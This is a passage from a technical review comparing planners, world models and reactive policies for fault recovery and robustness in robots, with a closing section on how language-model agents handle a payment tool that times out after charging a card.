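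$$\hat b = \frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{u_t},$$

which is $(4-8)/(-8) = 0.5$ for the weak motor. It then commands $-4/0.5 = -8$ and reaches 0 on the second step. With the wrong gear, it overshoots to −12, estimates 2.5, commands 4.8 and also reaches 0 on the second step.

A reactive policy can do the same if it has a short memory. Substituting the estimate into the planner's choice gives

$$u_t = -\frac{x_t\,u_{t-1}}{x_t - x_{t-1}},$$

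which depends only on the last two positions and the last command. A network that trained on carts with many different motors could learn this function, and it wouldn't predict or compare any outcomes when it acts. What brings the cart back quickly is the new information about $b$, and planning is only one way to use it.

Training on many motors can help even without memory. A designer who knows only that $b$ will be between 0.5 and 2.5 can use the command $-\tfrac{2}{3}x$, which shrinks the distance by at least a third per step throughout that range. However, a cart with a healthy motor then no longer arrives in one step. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) criticises policies trained on randomised simulators for this kind of conservatism. Its controller learns a model of the disturbances while the robot walks, and plans with that model.

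The table gives the cart's true positions, assuming that the strongest possible command is 20 in either direction.

| Fault | Planner with the old model, or policy $-x$ | Cautious policy | Planner or policy that estimates $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 2.7, 0.9, 0.3 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4 | 8, 4, 0, 0 |
| $b = 2.5$ | 8, −12, 18, −27 | 8, −5.3, 3.6, −2.4 | 8, −12, 0, 0 |
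| Position sensor stuck at 8 | 8, 0, −8, −16 | 8, 2.7, −2.7, −8 | 8, 0, −20, −40 |

### The wrong diagnosis

In the last row of the table, the motor is healthy and the first command takes the cart to 0, but the sensor still reads 8. The fixed policy commands −8 again, and the cart drifts away at 8 per step. The agent that estimates $b$ does worse, because the sensor showed no movement after a command of −8, which makes its estimate $0/(-8) = 0$. A motor with no strength would need an infinite command, so the agent gives the largest command it can, and the cart moves away at 20 per step.

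A dead motor would have produced the same readings, so no method could distinguish the two faults from these data alone. The robot needs another source of information, such as a counter on the wheels. If the designer had the planner's score penalize effort, an estimate of exactly 0 would make the planner stop because no command would seem worth the effort, and the cart would stay at 0, though only by luck.

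Even with a working sensor, the estimate of $b$ is less accurate after a small command. If each position reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.14. Dividing by a command of 8 gives an error of about 0.02 in $b$, but dividing by a command of 0.2 gives 0.7. When the cart sits at its target with no commands, the readings give no information about the motor, which could fail without changing them.

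Planning has a clearer advantage with faults outside the range a policy was trained on. If someone connects the motor backwards, $b$ becomes −1 and the first command takes the cart to 16. A planner that estimates $b$ from the formula gets −1 and commands 16, which brings the cart to 0. A network that learned to adapt only to positive values of $b$ might do anything. But the planner's method works only if its model allows $b$ to be negative, and many faults don't correspond to a number the designer made adjustable.

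### From Remote Agent to Rapid Motor Adaptation

NASA's Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of a few days in May 1999. It combined a planner, a program that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998, *Remote Agent*). Engineers had written down how each spacecraft component behaves when it works and when it fails, and Livingstone looked for the combination of component states that best explained the sensor readings.

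NASA tested Remote Agent with simulated faults during the flight. It reactivated a failed electronics unit, ignored a sensor that was giving false readings, and switched to a control mode that didn't need a stuck thruster. It handled the false sensor better than the cart did because Livingstone could compare several readings against a model of the whole system. However, a timing bug in Remote Agent's software froze part of the program during the first run, and the team had to finish the tests in a second run. A later version of Livingstone flew on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite. The planner's successors helped people on the ground schedule the activities of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, a more cautious use than letting the software control the craft.

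Remote Agent depended on engineers to list the possible faults. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. The robot kept several models of how its parts fit together and chose movements for which the models predicted different sensor readings. After each movement, it revised the models to fit the new readings. It then used its best model to search for a gait, which it tried on the real body. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

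Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019) took up this idea with neural networks in *Task-agnostic Self-modeling Machines*. Their robot arm learned a model of itself from random movements and could update that model after the researchers swapped in a deformed part. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) instead used a simulator to build a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot before deployment, with a predicted speed for each. After damage, the robot tried promising gaits, updated its predictions for similar ones, and found a working gait in under two minutes. It did this without diagnosing which leg was broken, so recovery does not always require a diagnosis. However, the method requires a body that can survive a few bad attempts and a collection that contains a suitable gait.

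*RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), gives the policy a memory instead. The researchers first trained a walking policy in simulation, varying conditions such as friction, the load on the robot and the strength of its motors, and giving the policy a compressed description of them. A real robot can't measure most of these conditions, so they trained a second network to estimate the description from the robot's recent movements and commands. If the legs move less than expected for those commands, the estimate changes, and so does the gait. The robot doesn't simulate any futures, so this is the closest real equivalent of the cart policy that remembers its last step.

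Later work adapted the method to two-legged walking and to rotating objects in a robot hand. The method is limited by the range of conditions in training, so training with moderately weak motors does not prepare a policy for a missing leg.

### Direct comparisons

*Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas, 2020) simulates the fuel system of a C-130 cargo plane. The plane has six tanks, each with a valve, so a controller can choose among 64 combinations of open and closed valves. A leak in one tank makes one side lighter, and the controller tries to restore the balance by moving fuel. The score is the total imbalance over the trial, so lower is better.

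When the tank readings had 5% noise and each controller could examine only half of the available actions, the total imbalance was 1,972.89 for MPC and 721.57 for reinforcement learning. The worst imbalance at any moment was 147.66 for MPC and 75.17 for reinforcement learning. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is more robust to faults.

The comparison is less favourable to reactive policies than it looks. The predictive controller looked only one step ahead, so it lost most of the benefit of planning. The learning controller also used the model during the trial, running simulated episodes of up to five steps to update its estimates of each action's value. It was therefore closer to a planner with a memory than to a reactive policy. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the result to this memory, because the learning controller averaged out noise over many samples while the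 predictive controller started afresh at every step. A planner that looked further ahead and filtered its sensor readings might have closed much of the gap. Both controllers also received an accurate model and a correct diagnosis of the leak, so the study did not test the part of recovery at which the cart failed.

In *Should we use model-free or model-based control?*, El Hajj Chehade, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested a longer horizon and a real reactive policy. Each controller decided every hour whether to charge or discharge a building's battery as electricity prices changed. The predictive controller (MPC) planned 24 hours ahead, using a neural network's forecasts of price and demand. The reactive policy learned from about 1,000 times as much data. The reactive policy's costs were 7.36% higher than they would have been with perfect foresight, while MPC's were 13.10% higher. When MPC received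 the true future prices and demand instead of forecasts, it matched perfect foresight, so all of its loss came from model error.

In a second test, the demand pattern changed between training and use, and the gaps were 2.58% for the policy and 4.40% for MPC. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues argue that the shift magnified the forecaster's errors, but their cost figures don't show this. Compared with having no battery control, the policy achieved about 83% of the possible savings in the first test and 84% in the second, while MPC achieved about 70% and 73%. The shift doesn't seem to have hurt the performance of either method, although the tests used different buildings and are hard to compare. The battery was never damaged, so the study is evidence about bad forecasts more than about recovery.

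The most relevant comparison involves ATMO, a flying robot that folds its body in mid-air and lands on its wheels. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (Mandralis, Murray and Gharib, 2025) compares a predictive controller with a reactive policy trained in simulation. The manoeuvre leaves little margin for error because folding tilts the propellers, and beyond 60 degrees even full thrust cannot hold the robot's weight.

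The predictive controller planned two seconds ahead and replanned 150 times a second. Its model assumed that the propellers respond immediately to commands, yet it worked on the real robot without adjustment. The policy transferred to the real robot only after the researchers added motor dynamics and observation delays to the simulator. But when thrusters partly failed and neither controller received information about the failure, the predictive controller recovered from pushes less well than the policy.

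This result goes against the argument that replanning gives planners better recovery. The planner replanned constantly, but each new plan assumed full thrust. The policy had been trained under somewhat similar conditions, in a simulator that varied the thrust by up to 20% in either direction and pushed the robot once per episode. Its input also included its commands from the previous ten time steps, about 0.2 seconds, which may have let it detect that the thrusters were responding weakly. Mandralis and colleagues did not test a planner that estimates the lost thrust, so the study compares a policy trained with varied thrust to a planner whose model did not account for the loss.

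*Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a drone that detects and diagnoses a rotor failure in flight, then passes the diagnosis to its planner, which chooses paths that suit the damaged drone. It flew through cluttered rooms and unfamiliar forests after a motor had stopped. Losing a rotor makes a drone spin fast, which also makes its sensors less reliable. The drone therefore needed four attached plates to slow the spin so that its laser scanner could still map the surroundings, because the planner needs that map as well as the diagnosis.

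### Correcting a learned world model

The cart's model has one adjustable number, while a world model that predicts camera images may have millions of parameters. Retraining all of them after a fault takes more data than a damaged robot can quickly collect. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) instead leaves the model unchanged and estimates a few numbers that describe how the actuators have shifted. The planner then adjusts its commands to compensate.

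The shift lowered the uncorrected planner's success rate by 22.3 percentage points on PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and by 14.2 points on the Cube task. The correction recovered 21.2 of these points on PushT but only 5.4 on Cube. A less structured correction recovered 12.8 points on PushT, so matching the adjustable numbers to the kind of fault mattered. Methods that also updated the model added 1.5 or 1.6 points on PushT and nothing on Cube.

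False diagnosis reduced success here too. The system normally waits for an alarm before it compensates. When it compensated from the start, success on Cube without any fault fell by 7.5 points, because the estimator found a shift that wasn't there. Under a real shift, starting early raised success by less than one point.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses an even simpler correction. After each action, the planner subtracts the predicted outcome from the real one. It then adds this difference to its predictions for other actions. If $m(a)$ is the model's prediction for action $a$, and the planner took action $a_0$ and observed the result $y$, the corrected prediction for another action $a'$ is

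$$m(a') + \bigl(y - m(a_0)\bigr).$$

This correction works well for the cart on a sloping floor that pushes it 2 units to the right at every step. Without the correction, both the planner and the fixed policy move from 8 to 2 and stay there, however often the planner replans. With the correction, the planner learns the push from the first step and moves from 8 to 2 to 0.

The benefit depends on whether the disturbance lasts. In simulated tasks of three consecutive steps, the correction raised the planner's success from 4–25% to 11–51% when one fault persisted for the whole episode (the ranges cover different tasks and image encoders). When a new disturbance occurred at every step, the correction changed success by −4 to 6 points. With no disturbance, it reduced success by 4 to 15 points.

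The cart shows why a correction can hurt. Suppose it sits at 0 and receives an independent random push at each step. An uncorrected planner's error is the latest push. If a planner corrects for the previous push, even though that push is over, its error is the difference between the two pushes, which has twice the variance.

The correction also assumes that the disturbance adds a force that doesn't depend on the command. A worn motor that scales the command breaks this assumption, because the error then varies with the command. *Counterfactual World Models* tests this on a simulated hand. When the fault added a fixed offset to the command, the corrected model explained 86% of the variation in what other actions would have done, compared with 38% for the uncorrected model. When the fault scaled the command, the corrected model explained at most 11%, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected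 model.

Misreading a scaling fault as a push, or a push as a scaling fault, can be worse for the cart than not adapting:

| Fault | No correction | Assumes an added push | Assumes a changed $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 2 | 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 2, 1.3, −2, 3.2 |
| $b = 1.5$ | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5 | 8, −4, 8, −10, 14 | 8, −4, 0, 0, 0 |

With $b = 1.5$, the cart settles without correction, while the planner that assumes a push makes it swing further and further. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect might therefore prefer the fixed controller, at least for small faults.

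### Learning for longer after the damage

If no simple correction fits, the agent can keep training. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated two-legged walker. This resembles reducing the cart's $b$ from 1 to 0.5, but the effect was much worse because a walker that moves one leg too little loses its balance, while the cart only arrives late.

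The walker resumed training and was back on its feet in fewer than 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. Averaged over ten runs, its reward ended slightly below the earlier level because it still tripped occasionally. The result is encouraging for recovery by learning, but falls do no damage in simulation, and a real walker might break something else while relearning.

Some changes need a new mechanism in the model, not only new values for its parameters. A model that leaves out wind will mispredict the effect of a fan, however carefully the robot adjusts the friction. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a language-model agent a physics simulator that lacked such mechanisms. The agent could run experiments, write code for the missing mechanisms, estimate their parameters and plan in the extended simulator. When a prediction failed, the agent could revise the code.

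EMPIRIC completed all 25 of its runs across five simulated domains involving dominoes, glue, balloons, heated water and fans. Three comparison agents that used the same language model without its procedure each completed 14 to 16. A version of EMPIRIC without the built-in parameter fitting completed 20, and one that ignored uncertainty completed 21. The comparison agents could also write their own models, and some did, so these results don't compare planning with reacting. They suggest that systematically revising and testing a model helps a planner, at least with unfamiliar objects. Liang and colleagues did not test damage to the robot itself.

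The uncertainty estimates made the most difference where mistakes were permanent. In the balloon task, the agent has to release balloons tied to a box so that the box settles at a certain height, and a balloon that hits the ceiling bursts. EMPIRIC completed all five runs. The version that ignored uncertainty completed three, the version without parameter fitting completed two, and every failure was due to a burst balloon. In one failed run, the agent relied on a prediction that the box would clear the ceiling by 15 mm, although its earlier predictions had been wrong by more than that. EMPIRIC used its past errors to reject such narrow margins.

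This revision takes time. The median EMPIRIC run lasted 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the agent that acted without a supplied simulator. That may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and experiment, but a drone that has just lost a rotor must respond with whatever model or policy it already has.

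## Changed scenes and unfamiliar conditions

An undamaged robot can still fail if someone turns its camera slightly or starts its arm from a different position. Developers of world action models (WAMs) argue that predicting the future helps with such changes. Their video models have already learned how objects move by training on a huge variety of clips, while a vision-language-action policy (VLA) learns about movement mostly from robot demonstrations, which cover far fewer scenes.

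In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), Ye, Ge and colleagues claim that their WAM, DreamZero, generalised more than twice as well as leading VLAs to new tasks and environments on real robots. The team is based at NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the result because it presents its own Cosmos 3 model as a foundation for WAMs in *Beyond VLAs*. The main independent comparison of WAMs and VLAs left DreamZero out. The released version was trained on private data and would have needed expensive retraining, and it takes more than 15 minutes to warm up.

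### Seven ways to change a scene

The usual test for such changes is *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a one-armed robot. It varies one thing at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, noise in the images, or the layout of the objects. Fei, Wang and colleagues tested ten robot policies, most of which succeeded on over 85% of the original tasks.

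The ten policies' average success rate fell by 62 percentage points when the camera moved and by 60 when the arm started in a different pose. The other five changes lowered it by 23 to 40 points. A second camera on the robot's wrist greatly reduced the loss when the main camera moved. The policy OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a wrist camera, and from 95.3% to 16.8% without one. Learning to predict images didn't protect the policy WorldVLA, which fell from 79.1% to 0.3%.

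Some of the apparent robustness was misleading. Rewording the instructions did little harm, but Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one set of tasks with no instruction. When they changed the instruction to name a different object, it usually still did the original task. Several policies also ignored extra objects on the table but failed when the target moved, which suggests that they had memorised where to reach.

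### World action models against reactive policies

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on both kinds of model in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* They also applied the same seven changes to RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and called the result RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. The two tables give success rates in percent for the most relevant models. MOTUS and VLA-JEPA are hybrids, which learn from video prediction but don't generate their actions from the video model.

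| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | π0.5 (VLA) | X-VLA (VLA) | MOTUS (hybrid) | LingBot-VA (WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.4 | 65.6 | 87.0 | 92.1 |
| Camera | 45.6 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 28.9 |
| Starting pose | 27.6 | 65.2 | 85.0 | 36.2 |
| Wording | 74.4 | 64.4 | 83.2 | 87.3 |
| Light | 49.6 | 63.1 | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| Background | 71.7 | 58.6 | 84.4 | 91.3 |
| Noise | 64.9 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 80.9 |
| Layout | 56.8 | 34.8 | 82.8 | 87.9 |
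| Overall | 58.6 | 53.1 | 71.5 | 74.2 |

| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 (VLA) | X-VLA (VLA) | VLA-JEPA (hybrid) | GE-Act (WAM) | Cosmos Policy (WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.9 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 98.5 |
| Camera | 75.4 | 23.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 75.8 |
| Starting pose | 77.5 | 89.7 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| Wording | 85.6 | 75.7 | 88.1 | 77.4 | 81.7 |
| Light | 96.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
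| Background | 94.6 | 96.0 | 93.4 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| Noise | 89.7 | 62.7 | 65.8 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| Layout | 85.7 | 71.8 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Overall | 85.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 | 80.3 | 82.2 |

A WAM wins on the first benchmark and a VLA on the second. LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because most of it comes from LingBot-VA being better at the tasks before anything changed. The overall figure there includes the unchanged scenes. Over the seven changes alone, LingBot-VA averages 71.6% and π0.5 averages 55.8%, a gap of 15.8 points. LingBot-VA was already 13.7 points ahead on the unchanged scenes, and it lost 20.5 points on average under the changes, compared with 22.6 for π0.5.

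Large differences between individual changes nearly cancel out in these averages. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, new lighting lowered LingBot-VA's score by 3 points and π0.5's by 29, and a changed layout lowered them by 4 and 22. Moving the camera hurt LingBot-VA more, lowering its score by 63 points and π0.5's by 33. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 beat Cosmos Policy after changes to starting pose, wording, background and layout, and the two were almost level on camera and lighting. Image noise is the only change under which the best WAM clearly beat π0.5 on both benchmarks.

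Zhang and colleagues show that Cosmos Policy still predicts a clean picture of the moving arm when the camera image is noisy, which may explain why noise does so little harm. With some unusual backgrounds, however, the model predicts images with distorted shapes and the wrong colours.

### A few degrees at each joint

When RoboTwin 2.0-Plus slightly changed the robot's starting pose, LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 92.1% to 36.2%. The test shifted each joint at random, typically by about 6 degrees and never by more than 13, and sometimes also set a gripper almost fully open or closed. Each figure comes from 2,500 runs, so chance can't explain the drop.

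Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from video is of limited use when the geometry of a scene changes, although a model that can predict how arms move might be expected to help bring one back. Their conclusion can't be the whole explanation, because MOTUS, which also contains a video model, lost only 2 points, and X-VLA, which doesn't, lost less than half a point. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists LingBot-VA at 83.0% for changed starting poses on LIBERO-Plus, where it did worse with changed cameras (40.9%) and backgrounds (53.1%). On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, it handled new backgrounds almost perfectly. The same WAM can therefore have quite different weaknesses on a different robot with different training data, and an owner couldn't safely infer how it will fail in one setting from how it failed in the other.

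### Training data, implementation and speed

The models differ in their training as well as in whether they predict the future. π0.5 learned from a wide range of robot and web data, which Zhang and colleagues think may make up for its lack of a video model. They fine-tuned π0.5 for RoboTwin themselves, but used versions of the other three models on that benchmark that their developers had already trained. The RoboTwin training set contains 50 clean and 500 randomised demonstrations per task, and the randomisation includes swapping textures and adding clutter, so some of the changes were not very new to any of the models.

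Implementation details can affect success rates as much as design. When Zhang and colleagues reran π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on LIBERO-Plus with a different implementation from the one behind the published figures, its overall success rate rose from 53.6% to 69.4%. This 15.8-point difference between runs of nominally the same policy is as large as the gap between LingBot-VA and π0.5 under changed conditions.

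The WAMs also took much longer to compute their actions. Each model outputs a batch of commands at a time, and Zhang and colleagues timed all the models on the same device.

| Model | Commands per batch | Time per batch | Relative to π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 63 ms | 1.0 |
| X-VLA | 30 | 195 ms | 3.1 |
| GE-Act | 36 | 300 ms | 4.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 16 | 390 ms | 6.2 |
| LingBot-VA, real-robot setting | 32 | 480 ms | 7.6 |
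| MOTUS | 16 | 1,175 ms | 18.6 |
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin setting | 32 | 5,230 ms | 83.0 |

LingBot-VA's 74.2% comes from the slowest setting, which refines each predicted future over 25 rounds and the actions over 50. The real-robot setting uses three and five rounds. RoboTwin robots carry out 25 to 30 commands per second, so a batch of 32 lasts a little over a second. At the slowest setting, a real robot would then have to wait about four seconds for the next batch, while a simulation can pause. Zhang and colleagues give no robustness results for the faster setting, so their study doesn't establish how well LingBot-VA would handle new lighting when running fast enough for a real kitchen.

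The WAMs in this study predicted one future along with one batch of actions, then carried out those actions without searching over alternatives. Cosmos Policy can score several candidates, but Zhang and colleagues don't report using it that way. Their results are evidence about video training and prediction, and only indirectly about planning as an alternative to reactive policies.

### Whether the prediction itself helps

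A WAM could benefit from learning to predict video even if it never does so while acting. *Fast-WAM* (2026) tested this with the model of the same name and found that removing video from training hurt performance much more than skipping prediction at run time. If this holds generally, prediction helps mainly during training, and a robot can get most of the benefit while acting from what is in effect a reactive policy.

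*iWAM* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM matched a model that generates the future and then infers actions from it under conditions like those in training, but fell well behind on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. The paper compares this to language models, which also seem to gain most from extra computation on unfamiliar problems. It proposes training a network to extract useful information about the future in a single step without generating images, since a robot hardly needs a high-resolution image of the sink to know where the plate will be.

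However, the model in *Faster-WAM* uses the same pretrained video model as Fast-WAM and performs about as well on ordinary LIBERO but better on LIBERO-Plus. The paper attributes the gain to relying more on the video model and less on the action module. Part of Fast-WAM's weakness in new conditions may therefore come from how it connects the two.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) find in *OpenWAM* that WAMs fit familiar conditions better and VLAs cope better with unfamiliar ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Zhang's group concluded. In their cleanest comparison, between two models with no pretraining on robot data, StarVLA, a VLA, scored 74.1% on LIBERO-Plus and Fast-WAM scored 51.5%. They suggest that errors accumulate when a WAM predicts many frames ahead, as in a planner's rollouts. That is an odd explanation for Fast-WAM's result, because Fast-WAM generates no frames when it acts.

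The rest of their evidence fits the explanation better. With noisy images, their own WAM, which predicts a whole video, scored only 39.8%. ImageWAM, which predicts a single future frame, scored 93.8%, and Being-H0.7, which predicts compressed features instead of pixels, scored 93.5%. So a WAM's resistance to noise seems to depend more on what it predicts than on whether it predicts at all, and Zhang's finding that WAMs resist noise doesn't apply to all of them.

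Wang and colleagues say that neither design comes out ahead, because the models differ in data, architecture and training all at once. Overall scores on LIBERO-Plus ranged from 53.6% to 89.0% for the VLAs they list and from 51.5% to 83.4% for the WAMs. They think the deciding factor is whether a model was trained on conditions close to those of the test. Their own WAM was trained on little data from one-armed robots with varied camera angles, and it scored 33.8% when the camera was moved.

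On real robots, the WAM did better than π0.5 even under changed conditions, using a robot hand that had not appeared in the WAM's pretraining. These results come from few runs, though. In a task of collecting shuttlecocks, the WAM succeeded in 6 of 10 familiar runs and 4 of 15 changed ones, while π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 and 3 of 15. The WAM's success rate fell from 60% to about 27% when conditions changed, while π0.5's stayed at 20%, so the familiar runs were a better guide to how π0.5 would perform under changed conditions.

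### Searching for a route through a new maze

A fair test of planning would give a planner and a reactive policy the same data. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this in simulated navigation tasks, using recorded movements without rewards. The planner used a learned latent model to search for actions whose predicted results were close to the goal. The alternatives included goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which uses the same recordings to learn a policy that maps the current state and a goal to an action.

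The planner performed better in layouts it hadn't seen, needed less data and made better use of poor recordings. The learned policies benefited most from large amounts of good data. One would expect this pattern if a new layout leaves most of the model valid. A step to the left has the same effect in a new maze unless a wall is in the way, so the planner can combine familiar steps into a new route, whereas the policy has to generalise from the routes in its data.

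This supports planning when a change calls for a new sequence of actions but each action still does roughly what it did before. Planning doesn't help when a camera has been knocked out of place, because even a perfect search would have the wrong starting positions. Navigating a simulated maze is also much simpler than handling dishes, where the model would have to predict contact between objects.

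### Blocked views, late commands and lost commands

Some disturbances affect the connection between a robot's observations and its movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs, but no planners or WAMs, on the 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. The table shows success rates in percent for three of the VLAs, from the mildest to the strongest disturbances.

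| Disturbance | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 92.5 | 95.5 |
| 10%, 20% or 40% of the view blocked | 62.0, 45.0, 21.5 | 41.5, 17.5, 7.5 | 52.0, 42.0, 19.0 |
| Actions delayed by 1, 3 or 5 steps | 72.5, 63.5, 35.0 | 59.0, 44.0, 14.5 | 65.0, 55.0, 42.5 |
| 5%, 10% or 20% of actions dropped | 73.5, 76.5, 72.5 | 64.5, 70.0, 64.0 | 70.0, 69.0, 66.0 |
| Motion blur | 65.0, 34.5, 0.5 | 56.0, 26.5, 2.0 | 65.5, 66.5, 64.5 |
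| Missing readings of the robot's own position | 69.5, 72.5, 70.5 | 61.0, 33.5, 6.5 | 68.0, 39.5, 0.5 |

Blocking part of the view reduced success the most overall. On average across the three fault strengths, the seven policies kept 33% of their normal success with a blocked view, 48% with delayed actions and 70% with dropped actions.

The drop from the undisturbed score is hard to interpret, because even trivial disturbances seem to lower the score by about 20 points. Saving the camera images as high-quality JPEGs lowered π0.5's score from 97.0% to 74.5%. With one extra object on the table it scored 75.5%, but with five it scored 93.0%. Chen and colleagues don't explain this, and something else in the procedure may have lowered the disturbed scores. Comparing the mild and strong settings avoids some of the problem. Dropping four times as many actions made almost no difference to π0.5, while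 lengthening the delay from one step to five halved its success rate.

Delays are probably worse because the robot keeps carrying out commands meant for a moment that has passed. A dropped command leaves the arm a little short, and the policy can correct for that using its next image. The same feedback brought the cart with the weak motor to its target without any planning. A planner given the length of the delay could predict where the arm would be when its command took effect and plan from there. A reactive policy could also learn to compensate if it were trained with delays, but these policies encountered the disturbances only in the test.

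### Failures that someone could see coming

A success rate doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted which runs would fail. π0.5 and TBD-VLA have similar overall success rates under Chen's disturbances, 62.7% and 59.5%. But strong motion blur stops π0.5 almost completely and barely affects TBD-VLA, while losing all readings of the robot's own position stops TBD-VLA almost completely and barely affects π0.5. An owner who has tested both policies under each disturbance can forecast these failures well, but couldn't do so from the average success rates or from knowing that both policies are reactive.

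Some failures are predictable because the policy is rigid. If it has memorised where to reach, an observer who sees that someone has moved the mug can expect the arm to go to the old spot. This predictability is useful, even though the rigidity lowers the average success rate. Models with similar success rates can also fail in different ways. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that WAMs often made more progress with the target object and disturbed other objects less than VLAs did, though the evidence comes from simulation and doesn't establish that prediction was the cause.

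WAMs also produce predictions that a supervisor or a program can check before the robot moves. *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Evaluation* (Zhao, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a WAM's rollouts to decide whether more computation is worthwhile before acting. Cosmos Policy's distorted predictions of unusual backgrounds could similarly serve as a warning. But the clean images it predicts from noisy ones could hide a failing camera from someone who watches only the predictions. Zhang and colleagues show examples of both kinds of prediction but do not measure how often a distorted one came before a failed run.

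## Language-model agents when tools fail

A language-model agent that books trips acts by calling tools, such as programs that search for flights or charge a card. When a tool breaks, the agent's only evidence is usually the text the tool returns or the lack of a reply. The agent's next action depends partly on which of three designs its developers chose.

### Three ways to run the agent

A *ReAct* agent decides one step at a time. The language model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again, a loop that *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) describes as thought, action and observation. Unless the model predicts and compares outcomes in its reasoning, the agent is following a reactive policy that also uses the long record of its earlier steps.

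A *plan-first* agent writes out all the steps before taking any. A program or a second language model then carries out the steps in order. Some of these agents write a new plan when a step fails, and others stop.

A *simulating* agent predicts the results of its candidate actions before choosing one. It can have a language model describe the web page or reply that would follow, or it can write and run a program that imitates the environment. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes agents that use these predictions to choose among several futures from agents that use them to screen an action they have already proposed.

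An agent that writes a plan is not necessarily a planner, because the plan may only list actions. "Search, hold, pay, confirm", for example, doesn't describe the state of the booking after each step, so it can't be used to predict what a failed payment would change. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that sensibly plans to open a window to let smoke out, but fails to foresee that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill.

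### A payment that times out after charging the card

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a €240 flight. The agent finds the flight, holds a seat and calls the payment tool. The payment service charges the card, but its reply gets lost, and the agent receives only a timeout message.

A ReAct agent may call the payment tool again, which charges the traveller another €240. It may look up recent charges, find the payment and confirm the seat. Or it may apologise and stop, and the traveller may then pay a second time by hand. The design doesn't favour any of these, so the agent's choice can vary between runs or with the wording of the instructions.

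With a plan-first agent, the outcome depends on the program that executes the plan. A program that retries failed calls will charge the card twice every time this fault occurs. A program that halts at the first error leaves the traveller with a charge and a held seat that will soon lapse. The agent checks for an existing charge only if the plan or the program includes that step. This behaviour is repeatable, and anyone who has read the program can predict it, but it may still be wrong. If the agent goes back to the language model for a new plan, what it does next depends on the model's output, as it does for the ReAct agent.

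A simulating agent can compare paying again with first checking whether the card was charged. If a third of such timeouts happen after the €240 charge, paying again wastes €80 on average, while a lookup costs perhaps €1 in delay. Checking is better as long as the probability of an existing charge is above 1/240, or about 0.4%. But a simulator that predicts only the most likely outcome will predict that the card was not charged, so paying again will appear to cost nothing extra. A simulator written as code can contain the same mistake. If it treats every timeout as an error before the charge, running it a thousand times will give the same wrong answer.

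| Design | Charges twice if | Stops if | Checks first if |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | the model treats the timeout as a failed payment | the model gives up | the model's next step happens to be a lookup |
| Plan-first | the program retries failed calls | the program halts on errors | the plan or program includes a check |
| Simulating | it predicts that a retry is harmless | it predicts harm from every other action | it allows for a charge that went through |

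The payment service's records show whether the card was charged, so the agent can't find out by running more simulations. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a simulator working from a fixed context may lack the evidence needed to predict what happens next. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a separate world model that estimates the current state as well as future ones. That suits this fault, because the agent doesn't know whether the charge has already gone through.

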